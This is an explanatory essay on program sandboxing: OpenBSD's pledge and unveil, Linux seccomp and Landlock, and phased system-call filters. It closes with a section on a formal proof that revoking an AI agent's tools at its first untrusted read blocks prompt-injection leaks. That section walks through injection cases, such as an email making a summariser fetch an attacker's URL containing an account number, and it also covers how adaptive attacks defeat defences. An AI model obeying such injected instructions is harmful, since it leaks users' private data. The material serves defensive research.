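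They also found that developers had changed many programs before the calls appeared in an official release. This fits a "magic 50 programs rule" of de Raadt's that Beck mentions, which apparently means that a mechanism has to work in about fifty programs before it ships. According to the flak post, even trivial programs are worth restricting because if the first hundred go well, the next hundred probably will too.

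OpenBSD developers are still adding pledge and unveil to programs. The *-current Changelog*, which covers changes since version 8.0 came out in October 2026, lists several programs that gained both calls, mostly tools for an old network directory service.

### Why adoption is high inside OpenBSD and low outside it

The two studies' findings are compatible because they cover different software. OpenBSD's developers maintain both the kernel and the system's own programs, so they can change either the program or the restriction when the two conflict.

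OpenBSD's developers changed patch, a program that applies a file of edits to source code. For one type of edit file, patch used to run a text editor called ed, which can run any command. Patch was meant to filter out such commands, but a bug let some through. Under pledge, patch would have needed the exec promise to run ed, so the developers rewrote it to make the edits itself. According to the flak post, this bug would never have existed if pledge had arrived a year earlier.

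OpenBSD's developers have also changed the kernel to suit the programs. For example, a program needs a network connection to look up a server's address. OpenBSD's own library marks the connections it uses for lookups, and the kernel lets a program with the dns promise use only those.

Someone who writes a program for many systems has less to gain from pledge, because each system has its own mechanism and pledge protects only the users on OpenBSD, who may be few. OpenBSD's volunteers can add the calls to other people's software, but they have to keep their changes working with every new version. The isopenbsdsecu.re review says this won't scale to big external programs.

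Pledge also seems easier to use than seccomp. In gmid, the code for seccomp took 549 lines and the code for pledge and unveil took 96. But FreeBSD's Capsicum needed only 28, and FreeBSD has the lowest share of packages that restrict themselves, so short code isn't enough to get a mechanism widely used. Alhindi and Hallett point out that however simple the call is, a developer still has to know which files and operations a program needs, may have to split it into several processes, and must work out from a crash what went wrong.

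That explanation is plausible, but they didn't ask any developers, and they say that nobody has studied why developers adopt or avoid sandboxes. Ruohonen and colleagues likewise infer from one committed project's success that adoption was manageable. I think who controls the software matters more than how simple the call is. A company that writes both an agent's harness and its tools is in much the same position as OpenBSD's developers, while someone who writes a tool for a dozen harnesses is closer to the author of an outside package.

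Neither study measured how many attacks the restrictions had stopped.

### Chrome and Firefox

OpenBSD's developers restricted Chrome and Firefox, two large outside programs that constantly read untrusted input. Chrome was much easier to restrict because Google had already designed it as a set of separate processes with different jobs. It was using pledge by 2016.

Beck lists the promises of five types of Chrome process. The process that renders web pages, and so handles the most dangerous input, has seven promises. It can read files but not write them, and it can't open an internet connection or start a program. The process that handles graphics can't open files. Both can receive files and connections that another process has already opened, so security still depends on what other processes pass to them.

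Firefox took longer. Breuil (2022), the developer who did the work, says in the talk *taming the fox* that adding pledge was fairly easy at first but took years to complete. Firefox has used pledge by default since May 2018 and unveil since December 2019.

Breuil wanted to place the calls as late as possible in startup, after Firefox had opened its devices and just before its main loop. The code was too large to rearrange, so he put them where Firefox already set up its sandboxes for other operating systems. To find out what to permit, he recorded which system calls and files Firefox used, adjusted the lists, and repeated this until Firefox stopped crashing. A list made this way covers what the program did during testing. Breuil suggests checking it again at every upgrade.

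Firefox's main process ended up with 23 of the roughly three dozen promises, including those for reading, writing and creating files, using the internet and starting programs. Breuil calls the promises somewhat wide and says sandboxing is very hard to add to a codebase that wasn't written for it. Beck's list leaves out Chrome's main process, so there is no matching figure and the contrast between the two browsers is only approximate.

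Some of Firefox's smaller processes have much tighter limits. One that decodes media can write only to the directory for temporary files, and one that handles network traffic for video calls has no access to the user's files. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has been slowly moving more work into such processes.

The isopenbsdsecu.re review criticizes Firefox's rules for allowing "pretty much everything", but that remark seems to date from 2019, before unveil was on by default. Unveil now hides most of the user's files even from Firefox's main process. By default, that process can load and save the user's documents only in the downloads folder and the temporary files directory. An attacker who hijacks the process can no longer simply read the user's login keys.

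Starting other programs remains a weak point. Firefox opens some downloads in outside programs, and users who want more of these, such as the archive manager and office suite Breuil mentions, have to add them to the list of executable files. Unless Firefox also limits the promises of the programs it starts, they run outside its restrictions, and a hijacked main process could choose which files to open in them. Screen sharing in a video call works only with pledge switched off for the main process.

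### Programs that keep too much

A program that can read private files and use the network can leak those files, and if it can also write files, it can leave something harmful on disk that takes effect later. In December 2019, the isopenbsdsecu.re review searched OpenBSD's source code for pledge calls that kept both network access and the right to write or create files. It found 29 in 20 programs, including the ssh client, the web server and the openssl command.

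This overstates the problem. The search excluded pledge calls whose promise list included "unveil", on the assumption that only those programs had restricted their file access. But a program that has finished unveiling its paths normally leaves that promise out, because doing so locks the list of paths. Beck names ftp, bgpctl and spamd among the programs that already used unveil in 2018, and all three appear in the search results. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Unveil* reports that 77 programs used unveil by October 2019.

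Some of the other programs need the permissions they keep. A file transfer program has to save the files it downloads, so its developer can only limit where it saves them. Agents will often need to keep permissions too. For example, a research assistant that saves its notes needs both web access and somewhere to write.

Other programs keep permissions they don't need because the promises are coarse. On OpenBSD, a server that accepts connections needs the inet promise, which also lets it connect to other machines. SerenityOS made accepting connections a separate promise, so its servers can give up the ability to make outgoing ones. Alhindi and Hallett found that the restrictions on arping, a small network tool, are also looser on OpenBSD than on Linux. On Linux, its developer used seccomp to allow nine system calls, some only with particular arguments. On OpenBSD, it pledges stdio and tty,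 and stdio alone covers 69 calls.

### An exception that stayed too open

Pledge has always made exceptions for a few system files. Library functions need these files at unpredictable moments, for instance to convert a time to the local time zone. Without the exceptions, many programs would have had to keep the right to read any file. According to an older version of the OpenBSD manual, a pledged program could open any file in the time-zone directory. Some promises gave access to a few more files, such as the list of known hosts for programs with the dns promise.

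The kernel granted these exceptions to the whole program, so an attacker's code could use them just as the library could. In March 2026, after a report from David Leadbeater, OpenBSD's developers issued a security fix. According to OpenBSD's list of corrections, the fix blocked paths that used ".." (the parent directory) to leave the time-zone directory.

The same fix removed tmppath, a promise that gave limited access to temporary files. De Raadt and Beck had once tried to extend tmppath to general use, failed, and invented unveil instead, according to the message that accompanied the change (OpenBSD, 2026). They left the old promise in place for years because removing it seemed complicated. Removing it took about two weeks, and developers had to repair 18 outside packages that relied on it.

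Version 7.9, also from 2026, replaced the general exception with a special system call meant only for the standard library. According to OpenBSD's changelog, a program can't write to a file opened this way or pass it to another process. Restricting the call to the library isn't much protection on its own, because an attacker who controls a process can jump into the library's code. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) describes an attempt to do this and open a file of the tester's choosing, which failed because the kernel also checks each path against a fixed list.

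According to the March message, the kernel didn't need to consider symbolic links (files that redirect to other files) because root doesn't put any in the time-zone directory. The isopenbsdsecu.re review reports that Alfredo Ortega later got around the restrictions by using root's permissions to place links there that pointed to forbidden files.

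## Linux's seccomp: what developers get wrong and what phased filters remove

Seccomp is the closest Linux equivalent to pledge. Both let a program permanently give up system calls. With pledge, developers name a purpose, such as looking up addresses, while with seccomp they usually list individual system calls, and Linux has several hundred.

Seccomp is widely used. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* that Android uses it to isolate every app, and that Docker and Kubernetes use it for containers, the isolated environments in which they run programs. In these cases, the surrounding system installs one filter before the program starts, so the filter has to allow everything the program does during startup.

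### How a seccomp filter works

In its original mode, seccomp left a process with four system calls, which let it read and write files that were already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. Since version 3.5 of the Linux kernel, developers have been able to write their own filters. A filter works like this:

1. The developer writes a very small program, either directly in a simple language called BPF or through a library that generates the code. The process hands this filter to the kernel.
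2. Whenever the process makes a system call, the kernel first runs the filter on the call's number and arguments.
3. Depending on the result, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process.

These checks add little delay. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) measured response times for nine popular servers and found that seccomp added between 0.1 and 10 percent.

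A seccomp filter can check arguments that are plain numbers, such as the one that tells the kernel which open file to write to, but it can't follow pointers. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, so the filter can't read the name itself. Jia and colleagues explain that if it could, another thread could change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. A filter can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but it can't allow some paths and forbid others.

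A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't allow something once and then refuse it, which OpenSSH's monitor does with signatures. Jia and colleagues show the problem this causes in runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes use to launch containers. Runc installs the filter, gives up its privileges, and then makes an exec call to start the container's main program. The filter has to allow that call, so everything in the container can keep using exec, even if it never needs to.

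A process can't remove a seccomp filter. If it adds more, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest result. New threads, child processes and executed programs inherit the filters, so a hijacked process can't escape them by starting a shell, as it sometimes can under pledge.

Inherited filters make it harder to give different parts of a program different permissions. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) describes web servers that start a new thread for each request. Each thread can have its own filter, but it also inherits the main thread's, so the main thread can't give up any permission that a request might need.

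### The no_new_privs flag and Landlock

An attacker can misuse a restriction. Some Unix programs run as root no matter who starts them, as ping used to. If an attacker installs a filter that blocks the system call for changing user IDs and then starts one of these programs, the program can't use that call to drop root. If it doesn't notice the failure, it keeps running as root while doing what the attacker asks. Attackers could once do something similar to the mail server sendmail, which Alhindi and Hallett cite as a reason for the no_new_privs flag.

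A process without administrator privileges has to set this flag before it can install a filter. From then on, starting another program never gives it extra permissions, so a program that would normally run as root runs as the ordinary user instead. The process can't clear the flag, and its children inherit it.

Landlock handles file paths, which seccomp filters can't. A process lists the directories it needs and what it may do in each, then restricts itself. The kernel applies these rules after it resolves a path to a file, so changing the path in memory doesn't help an attacker. Landlock works much like OpenBSD's unveil, except that Landlock's restrictions stay in force when the process executes another program. To get roughly what pledge and unveil offer together, a Linux developer has to use both seccomp and Landlock.

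### Seven developers and a 115-line program

Few Linux packages restrict themselves, according to the counts in the previous section. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers try to restrict a 115-line C program. All seven had used seccomp before, and each had an hour. Every two seconds, the program checks whether a port on a remote server is open and logs the result. When the log gets too long, the program renames it and starts a new one. The developers could change the code and use any documentation or tools they liked.

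Six of them produced a working sandbox, and no two sandboxes were the same.

| Developer | Where the filter starts | Calls allowed | Lines added | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the main loop | 9 | 19 | Forgot the call for exiting |
| 2 | Before the main loop | 11 | 43 | |
| 3 | Before the main loop | 22 | 298 | Allowed some calls just in case |
| 4 | Start of the main function | | 25 | Never got it working |
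| 5 | Before the main loop | 26 | 57 | Allowed the setup calls, forgot the call for exiting |
| 6 | Start of the main function | 11 | 58 | |
| 7 | Start of the main function | 27 | 45 | Allowed the setup calls |

All six working filters allowed the nine system calls that the main loop needs. Developer 1 allowed only those nine, which made this filter the tightest but broke the program's error handling. The program is supposed to exit with an error if it can't open its log, but developers 1 and 5 had left out a system call it needs to exit. According to Alhindi and Hallett, both had concentrated on what the program normally does and ignored the exit paths.

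Developers 5 and 7 made the opposite mistake. They ran the program under strace, a tool that records system calls, and allowed every call it listed. Strace starts recording before the program's own code runs, while the system is still loading libraries and setting up memory. Their filters therefore allowed 15 calls the program didn't need, including one for starting other programs. An attacker who hijacked the program could have used that call to start a shell.

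The position of the filter made little difference here. Between the start of the main function and the main loop, the program needs only one extra system call, to register its signal handlers. Developer 5 chose the later position but still allowed the calls used during setup, which removed the advantage. Developer 7 chose the earlier position, but the system had already loaded the libraries, so that filter didn't need to allow the loading calls either. A late filter only helps if the developer also works out which calls the program no longer needs.

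Developer 5 had asked ChatGPT to turn the strace output into a filter. The program ran for a while and then died when it tried to rename its log, because the recording had ended before the log was long enough to be renamed. Anyone working only from that recording would also have missed the rename call. Breuil's recordings of Firefox had the same limitation.

Alhindi and Hallett also asked whether the developers had considered opening files and connections before the filter took effect, as daemons usually do. Developer 3 hadn't, but thought it was a good idea. Developer 2, who had about half an hour left, said, "I don't want to modify my entire program". Rearranging the program this way would have helped only partly, because it makes a new connection every two seconds.

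The trial shows that experienced people can make a filter too permissive or too strict, even for a very short program. Larger programs have more exit paths and more rarely used features, so there are more calls to miss. Seven people are far too few to show how often developers make these mistakes, and Alhindi and Hallett say their results don't generalize. Nobody did the same task with pledge, so the trial can't show whether the trouble lies with seccomp or with sandboxing in general.

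Rossi and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that most production programs install one loose filter at startup and rarely tighten it. The claim may be true, but the trial didn't look at any production programs.

### Keeping a filter working

A filter also has to keep working as the software around it changes. In DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025), the developer Kristaps Dzonsons tried to measure how much effort this takes. He first compared the length of each mechanism's documentation and the amount of code needed for the same minimal sandbox. Seccomp's documentation was about seven times as long as that of the OpenBSD and FreeBSD mechanisms, and the difference in code was even larger.

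Dzonsons then looked at OpenSSH, which has a separate sandbox for each of several operating systems. The sandboxes do nearly the same job, limiting the child process to its own memory and the connections it already has. He counted how often developers had changed each sandbox's file over the years, and concluded that the seccomp version is a considerable burden to maintain.

These measures are rough, since a long manual may just be thorough and a one-line correction counts the same as a rewrite. Linux also runs on many kinds of processors and with several C libraries, so any sandbox for it would probably need more attention. But seccomp exposes developers to this variety, because which of several similar system calls a program makes depends on the C library, and the filter has to name the right one. Developer 3 in the trial spent much of the hour looking up variants of the same call that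 other systems might use.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected in 2011 when the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, wanted filters for their browser. Alhindi and Hallett quote him calling permissions for individual system calls "very dubious" and warning that such security ideas tend to become a maintenance nightmare. An agent harness that revokes tools by name could have a similar problem whenever someone adds or renames a tool.

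### Finding the point where startup ends

Several research groups have tried to generate filters automatically and tighten them once a server has started. Early work did this for containers, with separate filters for booting and running. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues applied the idea to six popular servers in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020).

Their method needs a person to name the function where the server starts handling requests, which they say is easy even for someone who doesn't know the code. A tool then analyzes the source code to find every function the server could still call after that point, and every system call those functions could make. Just before it starts handling requests, the server installs a filter that blocks all other system calls.

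C programs often store a function's address in a variable and call the function later, which makes the analysis difficult. The tool has to work out which functions the variable could refer to, and each wrong guess may add system calls that the server never makes. At one such point in the Apache web server, a standard analysis found 136 possible functions, of which only 7 were real. Ghavamnia and colleagues discard candidates whose arguments have the wrong types, along with functions whose addresses the program never stores in reachable code.

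*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) finds the boundary automatically, without source code. The tool lists all loops in the program, runs the server with some simple requests, and measures how long each thread spends in each outer loop. A server spends most of its time in the loop where it waits for requests and handles them, so the tool puts the filter just before that loop. This worked for all six servers.

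It also revealed mistakes in the boundaries that Ghavamnia and colleagues had chosen by hand. In the DNS server Bind, for example, the function they chose eventually returns, and the cleanup code then makes a system call that the filter blocks, so the server crashes instead of shutting down properly. Two of the seven developers had also forgotten that their program might need to exit. The 2020 tool's creators confirmed eleven problems that Rajagopalan and colleagues list, seven of which could make the tool block calls that a server needs. Ghavamnia and colleagues had tested each server with 100 requests, but ordinary requests don't run the shutdown code.

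Palit, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, three of the researchers behind the 2020 tool, changed their approach in *PhaseSeed* (2025). They point out that discarding functions by argument type can go wrong because C programmers sometimes treat the same object as having several types. In their new method, a developer still marks the boundary, but the tool runs the startup code, records which functions the variables refer to when startup ends, and then analyzes only the code that can run afterwards. The result is valid for one configuration, so an administrator who switches on another feature may need a new filter.

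To build their filters, Rossi and colleagues run each server's test suite, record its system calls in four phases (startup, listening, serving and cleanup) and allow only the calls they recorded. The test suites covered 79.3 percent of the code on average, so the filters could block calls that the remaining code needs. The researchers checked the filters by running the same test suites again, which wouldn't reveal such calls. Filters built by analyzing the code instead usually allow calls that the server never makes.

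### How many calls a later filter removes

The number of allowed system calls falls only slightly after startup. The table compares a filter for the main program's whole run with one for its serving phase, using the source-code analysis of Ghavamnia and colleagues and the automatic method of Rajagopalan and colleagues. The Linux version that Ghavamnia and colleagues used had 333 system calls.

| Server | Source code: whole run | Source code: serving | Automatic: whole run | Automatic: serving |
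|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | 108 | 104 |
| Apache | 94 | 79 | 92 | 92 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | 95 | 93 |
| Bind | 99 | 85 | 112 | 103 |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | 98 | 85 |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | 92 | 85 |

When the source code is available, waiting until the end of startup to apply the filter removes between 7 and 19 system calls. Without the source code, it removes at most 13, and none for Apache.

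Which system calls a filter blocks matters more than how many. Ghavamnia and colleagues picked 17 calls that attack code often uses and checked them on six servers, for 102 combinations of call and server. Their phased filters blocked 53 of these, while filters based on an earlier method, which apply the same rules for the whole run, blocked 35. They present this as a 51 percent improvement, but some of it comes from better analysis of which calls each server needs, not from phasing. For Bind, the better analysis alone cut the number of allowed calls from 127 to 99, and tightening the filter after startup then cut it to 85.

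Rossi and colleagues separate the two effects by using the same method for both kinds of filters. Across nine servers, a single filter blocked 55.9 percent of the dangerous combinations, and a filter for the serving phase blocked 72.8 percent. The difference of 16.9 percentage points is the best estimate of what the later timing contributes, although it depends on filters that may be too strict.

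The most valuable system call to block is execve, which starts another program and so gives an attacker a shell. In the 2020 results, only a phased filter blocks it in Nginx and Apache, while either kind of filter blocks it in Bind and Memcached. Neither kind blocks it in Lighttpd or Redis, because a few optional features that are off by default need it. Rajagopalan and colleagues' tool, which can't analyze the code as precisely, blocks execve only in Bind and Memcached.

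Taking the server's configuration into account helps with the optional features. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) blocks system calls that only disabled features need. Palit and colleagues leave out code that a particular configuration can't reach, and their method blocked nine more security-critical calls across the programs they tested.

Rossi and colleagues also tried a version without a one-way restriction, in which each phase gets exactly the calls it needs, even if the previous phase didn't have them. Trusted code in the kernel switches the filters and rejects any change of phase that didn't occur in the recordings. Compared with a single filter, this version allowed 35 percent fewer calls during startup, when a one-way filter can't remove any. During the serving phase, it allowed 22 percent fewer, compared with 21 percent fewer for the one-way version. For these servers,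 a one-way filter therefore removes almost as many calls as a reversible one in the phase where they handle strangers' requests.

### How many known attacks the filters block

Ghavamnia and colleagues estimated the effect on attacks using shellcode, the code an attacker runs after taking over a process. They started with 567 samples and produced 1,726 variants by swapping system calls for others that do the same thing. They counted a variant as blocked if the filter removed at least one call it needed. By this measure, phased filters blocked 72 to 85 percent of variants, depending on the server, compared with 53 to 72 percent for the earlier method.

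This makes the filters look stronger than they are, because an attacker needs only one variant that works. Rajagopalan and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counts a sample as stopped only if swapping in other system calls can't make it work. They tested filters from a corrected version of the 2020 tool on 535 samples. For Nginx, the share of samples stopped fell from 68 to 48 percent once they allowed for swaps. For Apache, it fell only from 84 to 78 percent.

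Their own tool stopped 30 to 77 percent of samples on the stricter test. The range in their introduction, 54 to 79 percent, comes from the version that ignores swaps.

With the filters recorded by Rossi and colleagues, tightening after startup blocked an average of 98 more of the 535 samples per server. All these figures come from comparing lists of system calls. The samples weren't written to get around these filters, and an attacker who knows which calls remain can write new code that uses only those.

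Filters also protect the kernel, which Provos and colleagues had to assume was free of exploitable bugs. If a process can't make a certain system call, it can't trigger bugs reachable only through that call. Ghavamnia and colleagues found 53 kernel vulnerabilities that their filters made unreachable in at least one server. For 13 of them, the phased filters protected more servers than the earlier method did, and 11 of those 13 involve execve or the closely related execveat. The 2022 work on configurations raised the total to 88. For 17 of the 45 kernel vulnerabilities in Rossi and colleagues' sample, phased filters protected more servers than single filters did.

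### What still gets through

All six servers in the 2020 study keep the calls for creating sockets and connecting to other machines, because a web server may need to reach a database while it handles a request. They also keep mprotect, which changes memory permissions and can make an attacker's data executable. Three of the attack samples rely on changing memory permissions, and no filter stopped them.

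File access is the largest gap. The phased filters blocked only 32 to 58 percent of the shellcode variants that perform tasks such as reading a file or adding a user, because servers open and write files throughout their run. Ghavamnia and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to read a file. Without a filter, the attacker can run the standard program cat to print it. Once the filter blocks execve, the attacker has to write code that opens the file, reads it and sends the contents over an existing connection. The filter allows all of these steps, although they take more work than running cat.

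An attacker may be able to run commands without execve. Cron, a Linux scheduling service, runs the scripts it finds in certain folders. If the hijacked server has permission to write to one of those folders, the attacker can leave a script there and cron will run it outside the server's filter. A seccomp filter can't read file paths, so it can't prevent this without also blocking the server's access to other files. Landlock could prevent it if the developer left cron's folders off the list of places the server may write to.

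Rajagopalan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also get around a filter by using a restricted thread to corrupt data that an unrestricted thread uses, causing the unrestricted thread to make the forbidden call. A developer who restricts only the thread that reads from the network therefore leaves an attacker the permissions of all the others. Memcached, for example, has threads that serve clients and others for jobs such as managing its memory, and the tool found six additional main loops that need their own filters.

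## A proof about agents that lose tools at the first untrusted read

The studies of seccomp filters compare lists of system calls, so they can show that an attack gets harder but not that it becomes impossible. But in November 2026, Brijesh Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, proved that for AI agents, a fence stops a whole class of injections from leaking anything the task wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof is in the paper that the example of Alice's email comes from. Dongol calls the framework PlanTERS, short for Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security.

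Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified all of the theory's roughly 31,600 lines. The coding agent Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and Dongol checked that the formal definitions match those in the paper. A mistake in the reasoning is therefore very unlikely. It is harder to know whether the simplified agents in the proof behave like real ones.

Tests can't settle the matter, because a benchmark contains only known attacks. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of those defences had been reported to stop almost every attack. PlanTERS instead assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when the model obeys them.

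Under that assumption, defences that need the model's cooperation fail. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text, perhaps by re-encoding it, and relies on an instruction to the model not to obey marked text. But for any model that obeys an unmarked text, there could be another that obeys the marked version. Dongol therefore proves that spotlighting leaks under any marking that keeps different texts distinct.

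### Agents that plan before they read

PlanTERS covers plan-then-execute agents, a pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe. Such an agent works like this:

1. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a plan, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The plan is a short program that can read data, call tools, compute, branch and loop.
2. Trusted software runs the plan and uses the model for steps that involve language, such as summarising an email.
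3. Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through a monitor, which allows or refuses it.

In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' version, an injection can't add a call to the plan. In Dongol's more pessimistic version, the model can't skip or change a planned step, but it may insert its own call between two steps, and only the monitor can stop that call.

### Leaks the task would not have caused

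A classical definition of security, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. Useful agents often violate it by design. Suppose Alice tells her agent to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. An attacker can then get the calendar by requesting a meeting, and Alice has accepted that. A developer could write down what the agent is allowed to reveal, but would have to do this for every task.

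Obeying an injection also doesn't always make an agent insecure. If an attacker emails "send your calendar" and the agent does, the attacker learns only what a genuine request would have revealed.

Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but uses a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

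A leak, in this definition, involves two runs of the same agent. Alice's secrets are σ₁ in the first run and σ₂ in the second. The attacker sends the same content in both but observes different messages, and can therefore tell σ₁ from σ₂. For each such pair of runs of the real agent, relative security requires two runs of the reference agent that:

- start with the same memory and contain the same secrets σ₁ and σ₂,
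- receive the same attacker content as each other, and
- still look different to the attacker.

The attacker content in the reference runs doesn't have to match the content in the real ones. The calendar agent therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the calendar too. If the agent also holds a password-reset code, it fails when an injection makes it send the code, because no email makes the reference agent do that.

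The definition comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and the Spectre attacks read secrets from those traces. In *Relative Security*, Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) ask whether guessing makes a program leak anything it wouldn't leak when run in order. PlanTERS reuses their definition and proof methods from *Relative Security* (2024) in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of checked proofs.

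One weakness of the definition is that it depends only on which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not on how much the attacker learns at once. In Dongol's example, a plan lets the attacker guess a secret once and answers yes or no. For any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart, so an agent counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the entire secret, although the reference agent reveals only one bit per run. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the attacker content in the reference runs can't depend on the secrets. The agent in the example fails this version, and agents with a fence pass it.

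### The monitor's rules

The simplest monitor in PlanTERS keeps a set *C* of the tools the agent currently holds. Two other settings are fixed in advance: *R*, the set of tools that an untrusted read revokes, and *G*(*v*), the tools that a trusted input *v* grants. The monitor follows three rules:

- **Call to a tool *t*:** allow it if *t* ∈ *C*, and refuse it otherwise. *C* stays the same.
- **Untrusted read from a source *t*:** apply the same test. If the read goes ahead, *C* becomes *C* − *R*.
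- **Trusted input *v*:** *C* becomes *C* ∪ *G*(*v*).

The monitor doesn't look at an email's content when deciding whether the agent may read it, so nothing in the email can affect that decision. If *R* is empty, the agent loses no tools by reading. If *R* contains every tool an injection could call, the monitor prevents the injection from calling any of them.

Alice's summariser starts with *C* = {Fetch, Inbox}. The model obeys the injected instruction to fetch the attacker's page straight after reading the email.

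| Step | No fence (*R* is empty) | Fence (*R* = {Fetch}) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the account number | *C* = {Fetch, Inbox} | *C* = {Fetch, Inbox} |
| The agent reads the email | *C* = {Fetch, Inbox} | *C* = {Inbox} |
| The model inserts a call to Fetch | The monitor allows it, and the attacker gets the number | The monitor refuses it, and the attacker sees nothing |
| The agent computes the summary | Alice gets her summary | Alice gets her summary |

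Without the fence, two runs with different account numbers fetch different addresses, while the reference agent never fetches anything, so the agent leaks information that the reference agent does not. With the fence, the attacker sees nothing in any run. This plan never calls a tool that the attacker can see, so the fenced agent also meets the stricter standard of noninterference.

Dongol points out that the summariser is secure with either Inbox or Fetch alone, and leaks only when it holds both. File access and network access are a similar pair in OpenBSD programs.

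### Where the lock goes

The plan can also do the revoking itself. In another group of examples, the agent can send messages, and its plan includes a call named Lock. After that call, the monitor still allows reads from the inbox but refuses every other tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock:

| Position | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
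| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Early | Lock, read the email | Nothing |

The late lock fails because the model can act on the email after the agent has the secret but before the lock takes effect. The middle lock takes effect before the agent reads the secret, but it can also fail. The agent's memory may already contain private data, for instance from an earlier session, and the model can send that data after reading the email but before the lock. Only the early lock ensures that the sending tool is disabled whenever the attacker's text is in the context. Dongol proves that the early lock is secure regardless of which single call the email asks for and when the model obeys.

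The automatic fence in the summariser acts at the read rather than before it, but it also leaves no gap, because the monitor removes the tools in the same step that puts the email into the context. A harness that delivered the email first and updated its list of tools afterwards would recreate the middle lock's gap. Harnesses that run several tool calls in parallel need care, because the monitor has to receive the calls in some definite order.

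Removing tools early is the opposite of the usual advice for processors. To defend against Spectre, programmers insert a fence, an instruction that makes the processor stop guessing until it knows which branch is correct. Derrick and colleagues recommend putting the fence as late as possible, just before the operation that would leak, because guessing saves time. That works because the leaking operation is already in the program, where the programmer can see it. In an injection, the attacker supplies the leaking call, which can come at any point after the read.

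A plan can also have the agent use up a permission before it reads untrusted input. One of Dongol's agents may send only one message per run. It sends the calendar before reading the attacker's email, so the monitor blocks any message the email injects. If the agent reads the email first, the injected message can use up the one-message limit, and the monitor then blocks the real reply.

### The fence theorem

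The theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure under these conditions:

1. The agent follows a fixed plan, and the monitor uses the rules above.
2. *R* contains every tool that an injection can call.
3. No trusted input gives back a tool in *R*.
4. Each obeyed instruction is a single tool call. Its arguments may contain anything in the agent's memory, including secrets, but the agent doesn't store the result.
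5. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which depends only on how many steps the agent has taken.
6. The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that the monitor lets through, but not their timing.
7. The run comes to an end.

Under these conditions, the theorem covers every plan, every choice of which texts count as instructions and every schedule. It also holds for runs that may never end, provided the model can't keep obeying instructions forever, because if it could, the plan would never run. For those runs, Dongol proves a version in which a new session restores the tools.

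The second condition is demanding because nobody can choose which tools an attacker will try, so in practice *R* has to include nearly everything the model can ask for. Even a tool for reading can be a problem. Dongol notes that the monitor for the agent with the one-message allowance still permits inbox requests, and that an injected request could carry a secret to an attacker who sees the request.

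A developer can use the theorem to check a plan without thinking about injections. If the reference agent reveals at most the calendar no matter what emails come in, then a relatively secure agent also reveals at most the calendar.

### Why the proof works

Dongol's proof runs the real agent and the reference agent side by side and shows that they stay in step. Two facts hold throughout:

- Both agents have the same plan position, memory and context, and their monitors are in the same state.
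- If the context contains anything untrusted, the monitor holds none of the tools in *R*.

At the start, the context is empty, so both facts hold. The proof then checks that each kind of step preserves them:

- **A planned step other than an untrusted read.** Both agents take it. Their monitors are in the same state and give the same answer.
- **An untrusted read.** Both agents take it. If the monitors allow it, the contexts gain some untrusted text and the monitors drop every tool in *R* in the same step.
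- **An injected call.** The model can make one only if there is untrusted text in the context. By the second fact, the monitor no longer holds the tool, so it refuses the call. The refusal changes neither the monitor nor the agent's place in the plan, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits.

When the real agent finishes, the reference agent does too, so every run of the real agent has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker content and visible messages. If the attacker can tell two secrets apart with the real agent, it can therefore also tell them apart with the reference agent.

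The proof relies on refusals leaving the monitor unchanged. If refused calls counted towards a limit on messages, an injected call could use up the limit without going through. The monitor would then refuse a planned message later, and the two agents would no longer match.

The proof doesn't depend on what the plan does, so it covers all plans. It also works for any other monitor that starts refusing injected calls at every untrusted read, keeps refusing them until a new session begins, and doesn't change state when it refuses. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) uses essentially the same argument to extend the theorem from leaks to unwanted actions.

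### Approving a tool or an exact call

When Alice wants the agent to reply to an email after reading it, one alternative to a fence is to ask her to approve the reply. In Dongol's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. Its memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

Suppose Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one message. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data, and the model follows it after Alice approves her reply but before the plan sends it. Because there is one approval and one message, the monitor lets the private data through. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply. A hijacked child process in OpenSSH can misuse its one signature in much the same way.

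If Alice instead approves the exact text of the message, the monitor allows an injected call only when it would send that text. Every approved reply is sent once and nothing else is sent, as long as the injections contain only instructions to send messages and the model doesn't follow them forever. Unlike a fence on the sending tool, this kind of approval lets the agent reply after reading the email.

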